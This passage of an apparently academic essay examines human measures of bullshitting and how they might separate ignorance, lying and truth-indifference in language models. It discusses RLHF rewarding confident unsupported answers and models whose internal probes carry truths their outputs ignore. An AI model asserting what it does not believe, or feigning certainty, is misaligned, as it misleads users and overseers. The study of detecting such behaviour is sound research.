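# Adapting Human Measures of Bullshitting to Detect Indifference to Truth in Language Models

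## Lying, bullshitting and not knowing

Bullshitting, as philosophers and psychologists use the word, means speaking to impress, persuade or evade with little or no concern for the truth. A liar believes something is true and tries to hide it, whereas a bullshitter may have no view about what is true, or may have one and ignore it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the word a technical term in a 1986 essay. Psychologists have since built questionnaires and experiments to measure how often people bullshit.

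The same distinction now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may give a wrong answer because of a gap in what it learned, or it may give one even though its internal workings carry the right answer. The two errors look the same to a reader but need different fixes. A gap can be fixed by supplying the missing fact or training the model to admit that it doesn't know, but more facts will not help a model that already carries the right answer. The human instruments might help to tell the two cases apart, if they really do separate liars from bullshitters in people and if the method also works on machines.

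### Frankfurt's liar and Frankfurt's bullshitter

Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, distinguishes lying from bullshitting by what each speaker has to know. The liar inserts a falsehood at one specific point in a system of beliefs to keep the truth out, so he must think he knows what the truth is. For the lie to work, it must also fit the truths around it. The bullshitter is freer, because he picks statements to suit his purpose without checking them against anything, and he will fake the context too if he needs to.

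Frankfurt's standard example of bullshitting is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about how God guided the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot, and whether his history is right has no bearing on that. He is not trying to give anyone a false belief about American history. Frankfurt also discusses Fania Pascal, who told Ludwig Wittgenstein after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein answered in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels. Pascal did feel bad, so she was not lying. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was offended because she offered a description without even trying to get it right.

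It follows that bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and still be wrong because of how it was made. Counting errors would therefore miss a bullshitter whose convenient statements happen to be true, and would wrongly flag an honest person with bad information.

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, explains how a listener can learn from a lie but not from bullshit. Suppose a friend likes to pass for an insomniac and always understates his sleep. When he reports three hours, a listener who knows the habit can infer that he slept more than three, because his lie depends on how long he actually slept. If the friend has no idea how long he slept and says "three" because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about his sleep.

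Frankfurt also thought that bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't know. Chatbots are often in that position, because millions of people ask them questions on every subject.

### What "indifference to truth" could mean

Zubia Landa (2025) observes in *On bullshit and lies* that philosophers still disagree about how to define bullshit, and in particular about what indifference to truth means. Several of their disputes affect what a test should detect.

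One is whether the same sentence can be both a lie and bullshit. Frankfurt came to accept that it can. Advertisers, he wrote in a later reply to a critic, decide what to say without caring what the truth is, and when they happen to know an unwelcome truth about the product they end up lying as well. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, try to work out which lies are of this double kind. They compare two people. Jerry wants to stay at home and watch television, so he turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother. Louise is selling an umbrella to a man bound for Chicago and tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. Both say what they believe to be false, and both want the hearer to believe it. The proposed test is a pair of counterfactuals. A speaker is not guided by the truth in saying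 *p* if

- believing *p* true, the speaker would say *p* for reasons *R*, and
- believing *p* false, the speaker would say *p* for the same reasons *R*.

Louise meets both conditions, because she would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella whatever she thought of the weather. Jerry does not, since if he really had been dining with his mother, he would have said so because it was true. So Louise is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying.

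Stokke and Fallis suggest this tentatively, and it reverses their earlier verdict on Louise. In 2017 they had treated the bullshitter's indifference as an attitude toward inquiry, the shared activity of settling questions through conversation. Louise is concerned with truth in this loose sense because she cares which answer the conversation settles on, even though she wants the wrong one.

The counterfactual test looks almost like an experiment, except that an experimenter sees sentences and does not see reasons. With the reasons removed, what remains is a statement about probabilities:

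P(says *p* | believes *p*) = P(says *p* | believes not-*p*)

Jerry satisfies this as fully as Louise does, because he says that he is dining with his mother whether he is or not. On that question, a liar with a fixed interest in one answer therefore looks exactly like a speaker who is indifferent to the truth. The same problem affects any measure based on how far claims vary with beliefs, including the Bullshit Index, a score that researchers have computed for language models.

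The philosopher Thomas Carson also criticizes Frankfurt, on different grounds. He argues that some bullshitters evade questions while taking great care to say only true things, because a falsehood could get them into trouble. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, quotes one of Carson's cases of evasion. An administrator at a university hostile to atheists asks a teacher whether a colleague is an atheist, which he is. The teacher replies that as a boy the man always went to church and loved singing carols. The teacher knows this is false, so Briciu classes the reply as a lie with a misleading hint attached. If the colleague really had gone to church and loved carols, the reply would still evade the question, but a detector that compares statements with beliefs would not flag it.

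Briciu addresses part of this by reading "speaking" broadly, so that it covers what a speaker conveys as well as what the words literally mean. Asked whether Smith has a girlfriend, Bea has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so she answers that he has been visiting New York a lot. Her answer is true, but its suggestion that he has a girlfriend there is bullshit. Briciu also makes the fault a disregard for evidence rather than for truth, so a man who trusts his gut against all expert opinion is bullshitting even though he sincerely believes what he says. This may well be closer to how people use the word, but it is a poor choice for testing language models because it no longer separates sincere error from indifference to truth.

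*Deeper into Bullshit* describes another kind of bullshit, which is a property of the text rather than the speaker. Cohen was interested in a certain sort of academic prose that he called unclarifiable, meaning that any attempt to make it clear produces something no longer recognisable as what the author wrote. Such a passage is still bullshit when an honest reader believes and repeats it. Cohen says it is a sufficient sign of unclarity if adding a "not" to a sentence leaves it just as plausible. Briciu objects that only plain nonsense passes this test, and reports Frankfurt's reply that many of Cohen's examples can be put into clear English, where they turn out to be trite. Unclarifiability can show that a paragraph is empty, but not whether its writer believed it.

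### Five sales assistants

A customer in an electronics shop asks whether a pair of headphones is waterproof, which it is not. Kotzee, writing on bullshit and assertion, says that people assert false things mainly because they are mistaken or lying. Frankfurt's distinction adds other possibilities, and one can imagine five shop assistants answering the customer.

The sincere assistant knows that the headphones are not waterproof and says so. The honestly mistaken assistant has read the specification of a different model and says "yes" in good faith. The ignorant guesser hasn't read any specification. She says "yes" because headphones tend to be waterproof these days and because it keeps the sale going. She is a bullshitter because she passes off a guess as knowledge. If she had said "I think so, but let me check", she would have been sincere. Another assistant has read the right specification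 but ignores it, and says "yes" to every question of this kind about every product. The liar has also read the right specification. She says "yes" because the truth on this point would lose the sale, but she tells the truth on other points.

| Speaker | Has the true answer? | To the customer | To a colleague, with no sale at stake | On a detail that cannot affect the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Yes | "No" | "No" | The truth |
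| Honestly mistaken | No, has a false one | "Yes" | "Yes" | What she believes |
| Ignorant guesser | No | "Yes" | "No idea" | A guess, if she has not looked |
| Knows but does not care | Yes | "Yes" | "No" | Whatever sounds good |
| Liar | Yes | "Yes" | "No" | The truth |

Four of the five give the customer the same answer. Asking again in the stockroom exposes the honest mistake and separates the guesser from the two who know, but it doesn't separate the liar from the indifferent assistant. That takes a range of questions, including some where a falsehood gains nothing. Frankfurt contrasts telling one falsehood at a chosen point with a general readiness to make things up, so the liar should go back to the truth on those questions, and the indifferent assistant should not reliably do so. This is only a tendency. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter pays as much attention to the facts as he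 needs to get away with it, so a careful one may tell the truth wherever the customer could look at the box.

The table also shows why the phrase "does not track the truth" is too broad for a test. It fits both the guesser, who has no record of the truth, and the assistant, who has a good record that does not influence what he says. Both are truth-indifferent, in the sense that their claims do not depend on what they take to be true. But the assistant also conceals, as the liar does, if concealing means asserting something false while holding the true answer. Frankfurt's essay covers both the guesser and the assistant without distinguishing them. For a language model, the difference is whether a fact is missing from the network or present but unused, and examining the network could reveal the fact only in the second case.

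### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Landes's example, a model given "I knocked my pencil off of my" might assign 50 per cent to "desk", 10 per cent to "table", 5 per cent to "notebook" and almost nothing to "legislate". Researchers can often read these probabilities directly. If a model assigns 80 per cent to "Yes" and 20 per cent to "No" after a factual question, this roughly indicates which answer it treats as true.

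Landes concludes from this mechanism that models only predict words, and then moves too quickly to the claim that they are bullshitting because there is nothing there to care about the right answer. "Predicts the next token" describes a network's output but little of what happens inside it. A network does better at completing "The capital of Canada is" if it has stored the fact, and we need experiments to find out whether it has stored it and whether it uses it.

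After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which DeVilling (2025) describes in three stages in *The Polite Liar*. Developers first tune the model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. DeVilling argues that people prefer full and confident answers to admissions of ignorance, so the chatbot learns to sound sure. For example, a chatbot asked when a parcel will arrive may reply "within 3-5 business days" without access to any shipping data.

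Despite the title, DeVilling describes this as structural indifference rather than lying, meaning that the reward favours the impression of reliability and truth has no influence of its own. That seems right for questions the raters cannot check, but it is too strong as a general claim. Raters usually mark an answer down when they spot an error, and developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a computer checks the result. A model trained this way would probably be sensitive to truth in some areas and not in others.

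### Can a model lie or bullshit at all?

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, is the best-known statement of the view that chatbots bullshit. It objects to calling a model's confident errors "hallucinations" and proposes Frankfurt's term, "bullshit", instead. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, the paper defines bullshit in general as any utterance by a speaker who is indifferent to whether it is true. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, which Frankfurt thought essential, while soft bullshit lacks that intention. The paper holds that language models produce at least soft bullshit, and perhaps hard bullshit too, depending on whether we can attribute intentions to them.

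On this account, everything a model produces is soft bullshit, including its correct answers. Gunkel and Coghlan, whose criticism Wyatt takes up, find that implausible because a chatbot that invents five journal articles has not done the same thing as one that finds real flaws in a draft paper. They add that models tuned for correctness do appear to track the truth. Wyatt proposes judging outputs and ignoring the speaker's state, so that an assertion is bullshit if its speaker offers it as a contribution to some inquiry and it fails to advance any of the inquiry's aims. This is a workable standard for the quality of answers, but it cannot help with the shop assistants, because four of them gave the same useless answer and the question was why they gave it.

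The more basic objection is that language models have no beliefs or attitudes at all. Lying requires a belief that the speaker contradicts, and indifference seems to require a mind that could have cared. A blog post, *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, presents a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* that calls it a category error to apply Frankfurt's framework to chatbots, because the framework presupposes an agent with beliefs and language models are not such agents. (Landes also starts from the absence of caring but reaches the opposite verdict, which suggests that this absence alone does not settle whether the framework applies.) The post's author nevertheless compared ChatGPT with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by asking both the same trick questions, such as what became of Gaul after Rome conquered Julius Caesar. ChatGPT more often questioned the premise, while DeepSeek more often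 accepted it and gave a fluent answer. The comparison was informal and produced no scores. The author defends it by arguing that one can say a system behaves as if it were indifferent without saying that it has attitudes.

DeVilling similarly argues that one can judge an output as a claim to knowledge, and ask whether the system had evidence for it, without attributing any mental state to the system. That is enough to fault the answer about the parcel but not to tell concealment from indifference, since both are unjustified assertions that differ in what the speaker had available.

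So measurement needs a somewhat stronger, though still modest, notion. A model believes a claim, in this sense, if its answers, probabilities or internal activity indicate that it treats the claim as true when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Its aim is whatever its answers shift towards when an experimenter changes the instructions or the rewards. Neither definition requires consciousness, and both give the experimenter something to vary and record, so evidence can count against the claim that a model asserted what it did not believe. The definitions leave open whether these are real beliefs. In practice, the indicators may disagree with each other, and studies that ask models the same question with and without a reason to mislead do not all define belief in the same way.

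### The vocabulary of measurement

The internal activity of a model consists of activations. As a text passes through the layers of the network, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and those lists are all that the next layer has to work with. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such lists. In the simplest version they collect the activations for many statements which they know to be true or false, and fit a weight for each number, so that

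P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth, or about something that went along with truth in the examples. It does not follow that the model uses the information when it answers. A fact that a probe can recover and the output ignores is just what one would expect from the assistant who knows the specification and does not care, and from the liar as well.

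Researchers usually report how well a detector works as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random case it should flag than to a random case it should not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC can mislead because it does not depend on how common the cases that should be flagged are. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a lie, and a detector catches 90 per cent of lies but also flags 5 per cent of honest answers. Its AUROC can be very good, but it will still flag more than fifty honest answers for every lie it catches.

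Psychologists call a test reliable if its results are consistent, even if it measures the wrong thing. A person who takes a reliable questionnaire twice should get about the same score, and people who score high on one question should tend to score high on others meant to measure the same trait. Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of this second kind of consistency, and it approaches 1 as the answers become more strongly correlated.

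Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations among answers to a questionnaire. If people who admit to exaggerating in front of colleagues also admit to exaggerating in front of friends, while their answers about dodging awkward questions vary separately, the analysis will suggest two factors. The Bullshitting Frequency Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists built on Frankfurt's definition, has two such factors, persuasive and evasive bullshitting. The method finds groups of answers that go together, but researchers decide what to call them. A factor named "bullshitting" may also reflect lying, because people who bullshit often may lie often too.

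Discriminant validity is evidence against that last possibility, or more generally, that a measure of one thing is not merely measuring a related thing. If scores on a bullshitting questionnaire rose and fell almost perfectly with scores on a lying questionnaire, there would be little reason to think the first measured anything distinct. With a language model, ignorance has to be ruled out as well as lying. If a truth-indifference score rises just as much when the model has never encountered the fact, it can't be used to distinguish the assistant who guessed from the one who read the specification.

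## The Bullshitting Frequency Scale and the studies that tested it

The Bullshitting Frequency Scale is a questionnaire on which people report how often they stretch the truth in everyday conversation, and why. Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020), in *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, presented it as a way to measure bullshitting separately from lying, and psychologists in Slovakia and Germany have since translated it. The scores are consistent, and there is fair evidence that exaggerating to impress and dodging awkward questions are different habits. It is much harder to say whether high scorers are indifferent to the truth or just tell a lot of small lies.

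### The twelve items

Respondents first read a short instruction to indicate how often they "embellish, exaggerate, or otherwise stretch the truth just a little" with other people. PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological experiments, reproduces the instruction in full. Respondents do not have to recall particular incidents, and the word "bullshit" does not appear. The answers run from 1 ("never") through "rarely", "occasionally / sometimes" and "frequently" to 5 ("a lot / all the time").

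Eight items measure persuasive bullshitting, including "When I want to impress the person or people I'm talking to" and "By pretending to know more about a topic than I actually do". The other six cover motives such as fitting in, making a story more exciting or changing someone's mind. The four evasive items cover situations where full honesty would be harmful or embarrassing, where a direct answer might cause trouble or hurt someone's feelings, and where the speaker would rather not reveal an opinion.

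A respondent's persuasive score is the average of their answers to the eight persuasive items, and their evasive score is the average of their answers to the four evasive items. The overall score is the average of the two, so each evasive item counts twice as much as a persuasive one. Someone who answers 2 to every persuasive item and 4 to every evasive item scores 3 overall, although the plain average of the twelve answers is 2.67. The scale's developers advise researchers to analyse the two scores separately, because most people do some of both. Among the 300 people who first took the final version, the averages were 2.36 for persuasive and 2.89 for evasive bullshitting, so a typical respondent reported doing each somewhere between "rarely" and "sometimes".

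### How eighteen items became twelve

Littrell and colleagues wrote 18 items based on several accounts of bullshitting, including Frankfurt's, Cohen's account of obscure prose and Carson's account of evasion. They recruited 391 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They removed 30 who failed attention checks or whose answers looked automated, which left 361.

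They discarded one item before the main analysis: "Regardless of whether I actually know what I'm talking about". Its answers were skewed, meaning that they piled up towards one end of the scale. Researchers often drop such items because a question that most people answer alike does little to distinguish between them. The skew was only moderate, though. Its z-score was 6.77, but this number grows with sample size, and with 361 people it corresponds to a skewness of about 0.9.

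The loss matters because that item was closer to Frankfurt's idea than any in the final scale. The remaining items concern motives and occasions, and none covers whether the speaker cares if a statement is true. The nearest two are about pretending to know more than one does and joining a discussion without being well informed. Both describe somebody talking from ignorance, like the shop assistant who guesses that the headphones are waterproof. No item covers the assistant who has read the specification and ignores it.

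Factor analysis of the other 17 items gave two factors. The first accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the answers and the second for less than 7 per cent, so most of what the items shared was a single tendency to admit to stretching the truth. Littrell and colleagues then removed items that were redundant or only weakly related to either factor, which left 12. Cronbach's alpha was .92 for the persuasive items and .81 for the evasive ones, and the two factors correlated at .76.

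To test whether two factors fit better than one, they used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which items belong to which factor and measure how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. The CFI measures fit by comparing the model with one in which no items are related, and its best possible value is 1. The RMSEA measures the remaining error, so lower is better. The two-factor model had a CFI of .97 and an RMSEA of .06, against .92 and .10 for a single factor. A good result was likely in this first check because it used the same respondents whose answers had produced the factors. The two later samples in the paper are better evidence, and they also favoured two factors.

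The instruction's wording about stretching the truth creates a problem that factor analysis cannot detect. A person needs some view of what the truth is in order to stretch it, so the wording suits a deliberate exaggerator better than Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator, who doesn't check his history. An ordinary liar who wants to close a sale could truthfully answer "frequently" to the item about persuading people, while an indifferent speaker might answer "rarely" because he has never noticed himself stretching anything.

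The four evasive items also fit Carson's careful evader poorly. Littrell and colleagues follow Carson in defining evasive bullshitting as an attempt to avoid lying. But someone who evades by saying only true things does not embellish or exaggerate, and so should answer "never" to all four items.

### The comparison with lying

For their second study, Littrell and colleagues gave the twelve items to 317 new respondents, along with the *Lying in Everyday Situations (LiES) scale* (Hart, Jones and colleagues, 2019), a questionnaire that is freely available to researchers. Respondents rate how well each of its 14 statements describes them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven statements concern relational lying, such as "I lie to stay out of arguments with people". The other seven concern vindictive lying, such as "I lie for revenge", although two of these are about lying for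 excitement or amusement.

Some evidence suggests that the lying scale measures what it should. Curtis and Hart (2020), in *Pathological Lying*, surveyed 623 people, of whom 83 reported that they considered themselves pathological liars or that others did. Those 83 averaged 50.8 out of a possible 98 on the lying scale, compared with 34.9 for everyone else. These are all self-reports, though some of the 83 were reporting other people's judgement of them. Littrell and colleagues did not run a comparable test on people whom others consider bullshitters.

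The researchers compared four models of the combined 26 items. One model had a single factor for all the items. The others had two factors (bullshitting and lying), three (bullshitting and the two kinds of lying) or four (the two kinds of bullshitting and the two kinds of lying). The four-factor model fitted best, and they concluded that bullshitting and lying are distinct.

The best of the four models had a CFI of .91 and an RMSEA of .08, which is just acceptable by the conventions used in *It is double pleasure to deceive the deceiver* (Blötner and Bergold, 2023). Under those conventions, a CFI near .95 and an RMSEA near .06 indicate good fit, while values near .90 and .08 indicate acceptable fit.

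Even a perfect fit would be weaker evidence that bullshitting is distinct from lying than the paper suggests. The winning model also separates relational from vindictive lying, though both are kinds of lying. Groups of items can form separate factors because they concern different occasions or use different formats. Here the bullshitting items used five points and asked about frequency, while the lying items used seven points and asked for agreement. The bullshitting instruction mentions stretching the truth "just a little", whereas every lying item contains the word "lie" or "lies". A fairer test would present the same occasions in both wordings, so that each person rated both "I stretch the truth to avoid trouble" and "I lie to avoid trouble" on the same scale.

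The correlations also cast some doubt on the claim. Overall bullshitting and overall lying correlated at .65, or about .71 after correcting for the imperfect reliability of both questionnaires. The two halves of the bullshitting scale correlated at .67, only slightly above the uncorrected .65. Relational and vindictive lying correlated at only .34, so the two kinds of lying were less strongly related to each other than overall bullshitting was to overall lying.

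Littrell and colleagues rely partly on a difference in moral attitudes. Respondents also completed an eight-item questionnaire about how acceptable it is to lie, and its scores correlated at .54 with lying but only .40 with bullshitting. The researchers tested the difference between these correlations with a formula for two separate groups, although both came from the same people, and got a z of 2.26. The formula for a single group gives about 3.5, so the evidence for a difference is stronger than they reported.

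It's less clear what the gap means. The paper describes frequent bullshitters as finding lying less acceptable than frequent liars do. But both correlations are positive, so people who reported more bullshitting also tended to be more tolerant of lying. Self-regard showed a similar pattern, correlating at −.22 with bullshitting and −.37 with lying. The correlations with open-minded thinking and cognitive ability did not differ reliably between the two scales.

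A simpler explanation would be that the bullshitting scale measures mild dishonesty and the lying scale measures more serious dishonesty. If so, we would expect the two scales to correlate highly, and the lying scale to be more strongly linked to approval of lying and low self-regard. Both patterns appear in the data. The authors also describe bullshitting as a less severe distortion than lying, but Frankfurt's distinction is not based on severity, since even a tiny fib about liking a sweater is a lie if the speaker knows it to be false.

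The researchers do have a good reason for wanting a separate measure, because earlier studies of everyday lying often counted everything misleading as a lie. A well-known 1996 study by Bella DePaulo and her co-workers, for example, included exaggerations and subtle evasions along with outright falsehoods. A scale that covers only exaggeration and evasion can help separate them from outright falsehoods. It still can't identify who knew the truth when they spoke, because none of these questionnaires records what a respondent believed on any particular occasion.

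### Persuading and evading

Before their third study, Littrell and colleagues reworded some items, and three of the new versions replaced old ones. The correlation between the two factors fell from .76 to .59, so the revised scale separates persuasion from evasion more clearly. But their comparison with lying used the earlier version of the scale, not this final one.

The change may well have brought the evasive items closer to lying. Two of the three discarded items were about avoiding a direct answer and bluffing one's way out of a conversation. The new items are about situations where a direct answer would hurt someone's feelings or get the speaker into trouble. Hart and colleagues' lying scale already has an item about lying to spare another's feelings. Littrell and colleagues left that scale out of the third study, so they could not check whether the overlap had grown.

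The researchers did use three tasks that come closer to behaviour. In two, respondents could claim knowledge of politics, including terms or propositions that the researchers had invented. Claiming to know the invented items is called overclaiming. The third was a new social decision task with four short stories about everyday encounters. Each story came with a truthful reply, a lie and an evasive reply, and respondents rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to give each. Of the 398 people recruited, 300 remained after the usual checks.

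| | Persuasive score | Evasive score |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming, political terms | .18 | −.03 |
| Overclaiming, political propositions | .15 | .05 |
| Would tell the truth | .05 | −.10 |
| Would lie | .40 | .39 |
| Would evade | −.03 | .12 |

People with high evasive scores were slightly more likely to say they would evade (a correlation of .12) but much more likely to say they would lie (.39). Persuasive scores predicted lying equally well. The score for evasive replies was somewhat less reliable than the score for lies, which would lower its correlations a little, but not enough to explain the gap. People who report stretching the truth to avoid trouble seem mostly to mean that they tell lies, as one would expect from the wording of the instruction.

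Littrell and colleagues emphasize a different result, which they call a complete dissociation between the subscales. It depends on partial correlations, which estimate how one subscale relates to a task among people with the same score on the other subscale. With *e* for the evasive score, *p* for the persuasive score and *o* for overclaiming, the formula is

r(e,o given p) = (r(e,o) − r(e,p) · r(o,p)) / √((1 − r(e,p)²)(1 − r(o,p)²))

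The two subscales correlated at .62 in this sample. Inserting that and the figures for political terms gives

(−.03 − .62 × .18) / √((1 − .62²)(1 − .18²)) ≈ −.18

which matches the reported −.19 apart from rounding. The persuasive subscale's correlation with overclaiming, adjusted in the same way, was .26. Truthful and evasive replies also had partial correlations of opposite sign with the two subscales.

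This is decent evidence that the subscales measure different things, but we should be careful about describing it as a difference between two types of person. Most people who score high on one subscale also score high on the other. Evasive scores were almost unrelated to overclaiming (−.03) before the adjustment, and the negative figure after it applies only to people who are more evasive than their persuasive score predicts. Both subscales also still predicted lying after the adjustment, at .22 and .19, so the difference in how they relate to overclaiming doesn't help distinguish bullshitting from lying.

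### Whether bullshitters fall for bullshit

In *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021) reported three studies with 826 people in total and found that people who bullshit to persuade, rather than to evade, were easier to fool. Some researchers had previously found that good liars are also good at detecting lies, which suggested that bullshitters might be hard to fool.

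*It turns out you can bullshit a bullshitter after all* (Young, 2021) describes the first study, in which 219 adults completed the Bullshitting Frequency Scale and rated the profundity of ten grammatical but empty sentences built from buzzwords. They also judged pseudo-scientific sentences containing terms such as "entropy" and rated the accuracy of five true and five fake news items. People who reported more persuasive bullshitting were more receptive to the empty sentences, the pseudo-scientific sentences and the fake news. Evasive bullshitting was unrelated to receptivity to either type of sentence, but people who reported more of it were less likely to believe the fake news.

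High ratings for empty sentences might only show that some people rate everything highly, so a later study in the paper mixed in sentences with a real point, such as one about a river cutting through rock by persistence. Persuasive bullshitters were poor at telling these from the empty sentences, while evasive bullshitters were better than average. According to the paper's abstract, the link between persuasive bullshitting and being misled also held after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and analytic thinking style.

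This finding may be the best sign that the persuasive subscale measures something besides lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth and has no obvious reason to be bad at recognising it. The evidence is indirect, since Young describes comparing persuasive bullshitters with evasive ones, not with liars. A persuasive bullshitter who mistakes an empty sentence for a deep one may repeat it in good faith. That person is closer to the honestly mistaken shop assistant, or to the guesser, than to someone who knows the truth and doesn't care about it.

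### Translations and later samples

Čavojová and Brezina (2021), in *Everybody Bullshits Sometimes*, translated the original twelve items into Slovak and gave them to a representative sample of 666 adults. A two-factor model again fitted better than a one-factor model (CFI .98 against .95, RMSEA .06 against .08). But the two scores correlated at .76, so people who reported more of one kind of bullshitting usually reported more of the other.

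The researchers also expected persuasive bullshitters to be overconfident. Participants answered ten factual questions about migration and then estimated how many they had got right. Those who reported more bullshitting of either kind tended to underestimate their scores slightly. Once the researchers controlled for evasive bullshitting, persuasive bullshitters felt they knew more about migration, but they no longer misjudged their scores in either direction.

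The paper's other main finding, Čavojová and Brezina's report that persuasive bullshitters show more myside bias, needs more caution. Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments by whether one already agrees with the conclusion. Participants rated how factual they found three arguments for multiculturalism and three against it, and the researchers subtracted the second average from the first. A high score means that someone found the favourable arguments more factual, whatever their own opinion. Myside bias would appear in how closely the ratings follow the rater's attitudes. They followed attitudes slightly less closely among people who reported more bullshitting, which on this reading suggests that these people showed less myside bias.

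Blötner and Bergold translated the scale into German and tested it on 525 participants, mostly university students. The two-factor model again fit best, with alphas of .87 for persuasive and .73 for evasive bullshitting. Blötner (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Interactions Between Machiavellianism and Verbal Reasoning in “Bullshit” Production* and reports a correlation of .47 between the two scores, the lowest so far. Persuasive bullshitting correlated at .39 with the part of Machiavellianism that involves manipulating people to get what one wants, while evasive bullshitting correlated at .15. So persuasive bullshitters describe themselves as rather calculating, which is compatible with indifference to truth but equally compatible with lying.

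In the most recent test, *A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter*, Janičík and Čavojová (2025) surveyed 390 Slovak adults with a version of the scale that included at least some of the reworded items.

| Sample | People | Items | Alpha, persuasive / evasive | Correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littrell and colleagues, first study | 361 | Original | .92 / .81 | .68 |
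| Littrell and colleagues, second study | 317 | Original | .92 / .82 | .67 |
| Littrell and colleagues, third study | 300 | Revised | .93 / .85 | .62 |
| Čavojová and Brezina | 666 | Original | .93 / .81 | .76 |
| Blötner and Bergold | 525 | Revised | .87 / .73 | .47 |
| Janičík and Čavojová | 390 | Revised | .91 / .79 | .66 |

The reworded items seem to separate the two kinds of bullshitting a little better, although the German figure is low partly because the evasive items are less reliable in German. Reliability is otherwise good in three languages. None of these translators repeated the comparison with the lying scale.

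### Whether people can report their own bullshitting

Respondents may bullshit when answering a questionnaire about bullshitting. Littrell and colleagues respond that their samples matched earlier research, in which only a small proportion of people reported frequent dishonesty. Other studies had found that people's ratings of their own honesty agree with ratings by those who know them, and that people who admit to lying also cheat more when given the chance. In Littrell and colleagues' own data, people with higher persuasive bullshitting scores also overclaimed more, and overclaiming is a measure of behavior rather than a self-report.

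Evidence from other studies is reassuring about self-reports of lying. A liar knows when he has lied and can admit it on an anonymous form. Some people even admit to lying on the form itself. Curtis and Hart excluded nine participants who said they had lied in some of their answers, and 41 of Blötner and Bergold's participants said they had not taken part honestly. Bullshitting is harder to report because the speaker may never have noticed it, as Čavojová and Brezina point out about their own results. People who recognise gaps in their knowledge are probably better at catching themselves pretending, so they may report more bullshitting than people who pretend just as often without realising it. If so, the speakers most indifferent to the truth could get low scores.

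The link with overclaiming was weak to begin with. In the first study, the overall score correlated with overclaiming at .19. In the third, only the persuasive score did, at .18 and .15. Janičík and Čavojová found no such link, with correlations of −.03 for persuasive bullshitting and −.01 for evasive. They had planned for a sample large enough to detect a correlation of .20 with 95 per cent probability. They also had participants write explanations of invented concepts, and independent raters' judgements of how convincing these were had no relation to how much bullshitting the writers had reported. They point out that their overclaiming task differed from the original and that nearly a quarter of participants correctly denied knowing any of its four invented concepts.

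Careless answering might explain why the American results were stronger. Someone who clicks at random will average about 3 on the bullshitting scale, well above the typical persuasive score of 2.4. The same person will claim to know invented terms and do badly on arithmetic and vocabulary questions. A few such respondents would be enough to link persuasive bullshitting with overclaiming and low ability. They would affect evasive scores less because the average evasive score is already close to 3. Littrell and colleagues removed many suspect respondents, including some who answered mathematics problems with remarks such as "GOOD AND USE FULL SURVEY", but they probably missed some.

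Their lying data fit this suspicion. On a seven-point scale where random clicking would average 4, vindictive lying averaged 1.9 and correlated at −.28 with cognitive ability, while relational lying averaged 3.8 and correlated at .06. In the 2025 Slovak sample, persuasive bullshitting was unrelated to both verbal ability (−.01) and overclaiming. Janičík and Čavojová used a different ability test, so this is not conclusive, but none of the scale's behavioural results has been replicated outside the original authors' own samples.

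## Human tests of behaviour

People who don't notice that they are bullshitting cannot report it on a questionnaire, so psychologists have also given people an opportunity to bullshit and recorded what they did. In one kind of test, people say how familiar they are with a list of things, some of which do not exist. In another, they write opinions, and the experimenter varies how much they know, whether they have to answer and who will read what they write.

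### The overclaiming technique

Overclaiming tests began with a 1972 consumer survey in which Phillips and Clancy asked people about products that did not exist, so any claim to know them was false. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, mixed invented items with real ones, because people who exaggerate their knowledge should do so for both. Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, from fine arts to consumer products. Each category contains 12 real items and 3 plausible invented ones. Respondents rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

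Paulhus and colleagues score the answers with signal detection analysis, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". It needs two proportions. The hit rate *H* is the share of real items that a person claims to know, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of invented items that the person claims to know. The two scores are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

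where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1.

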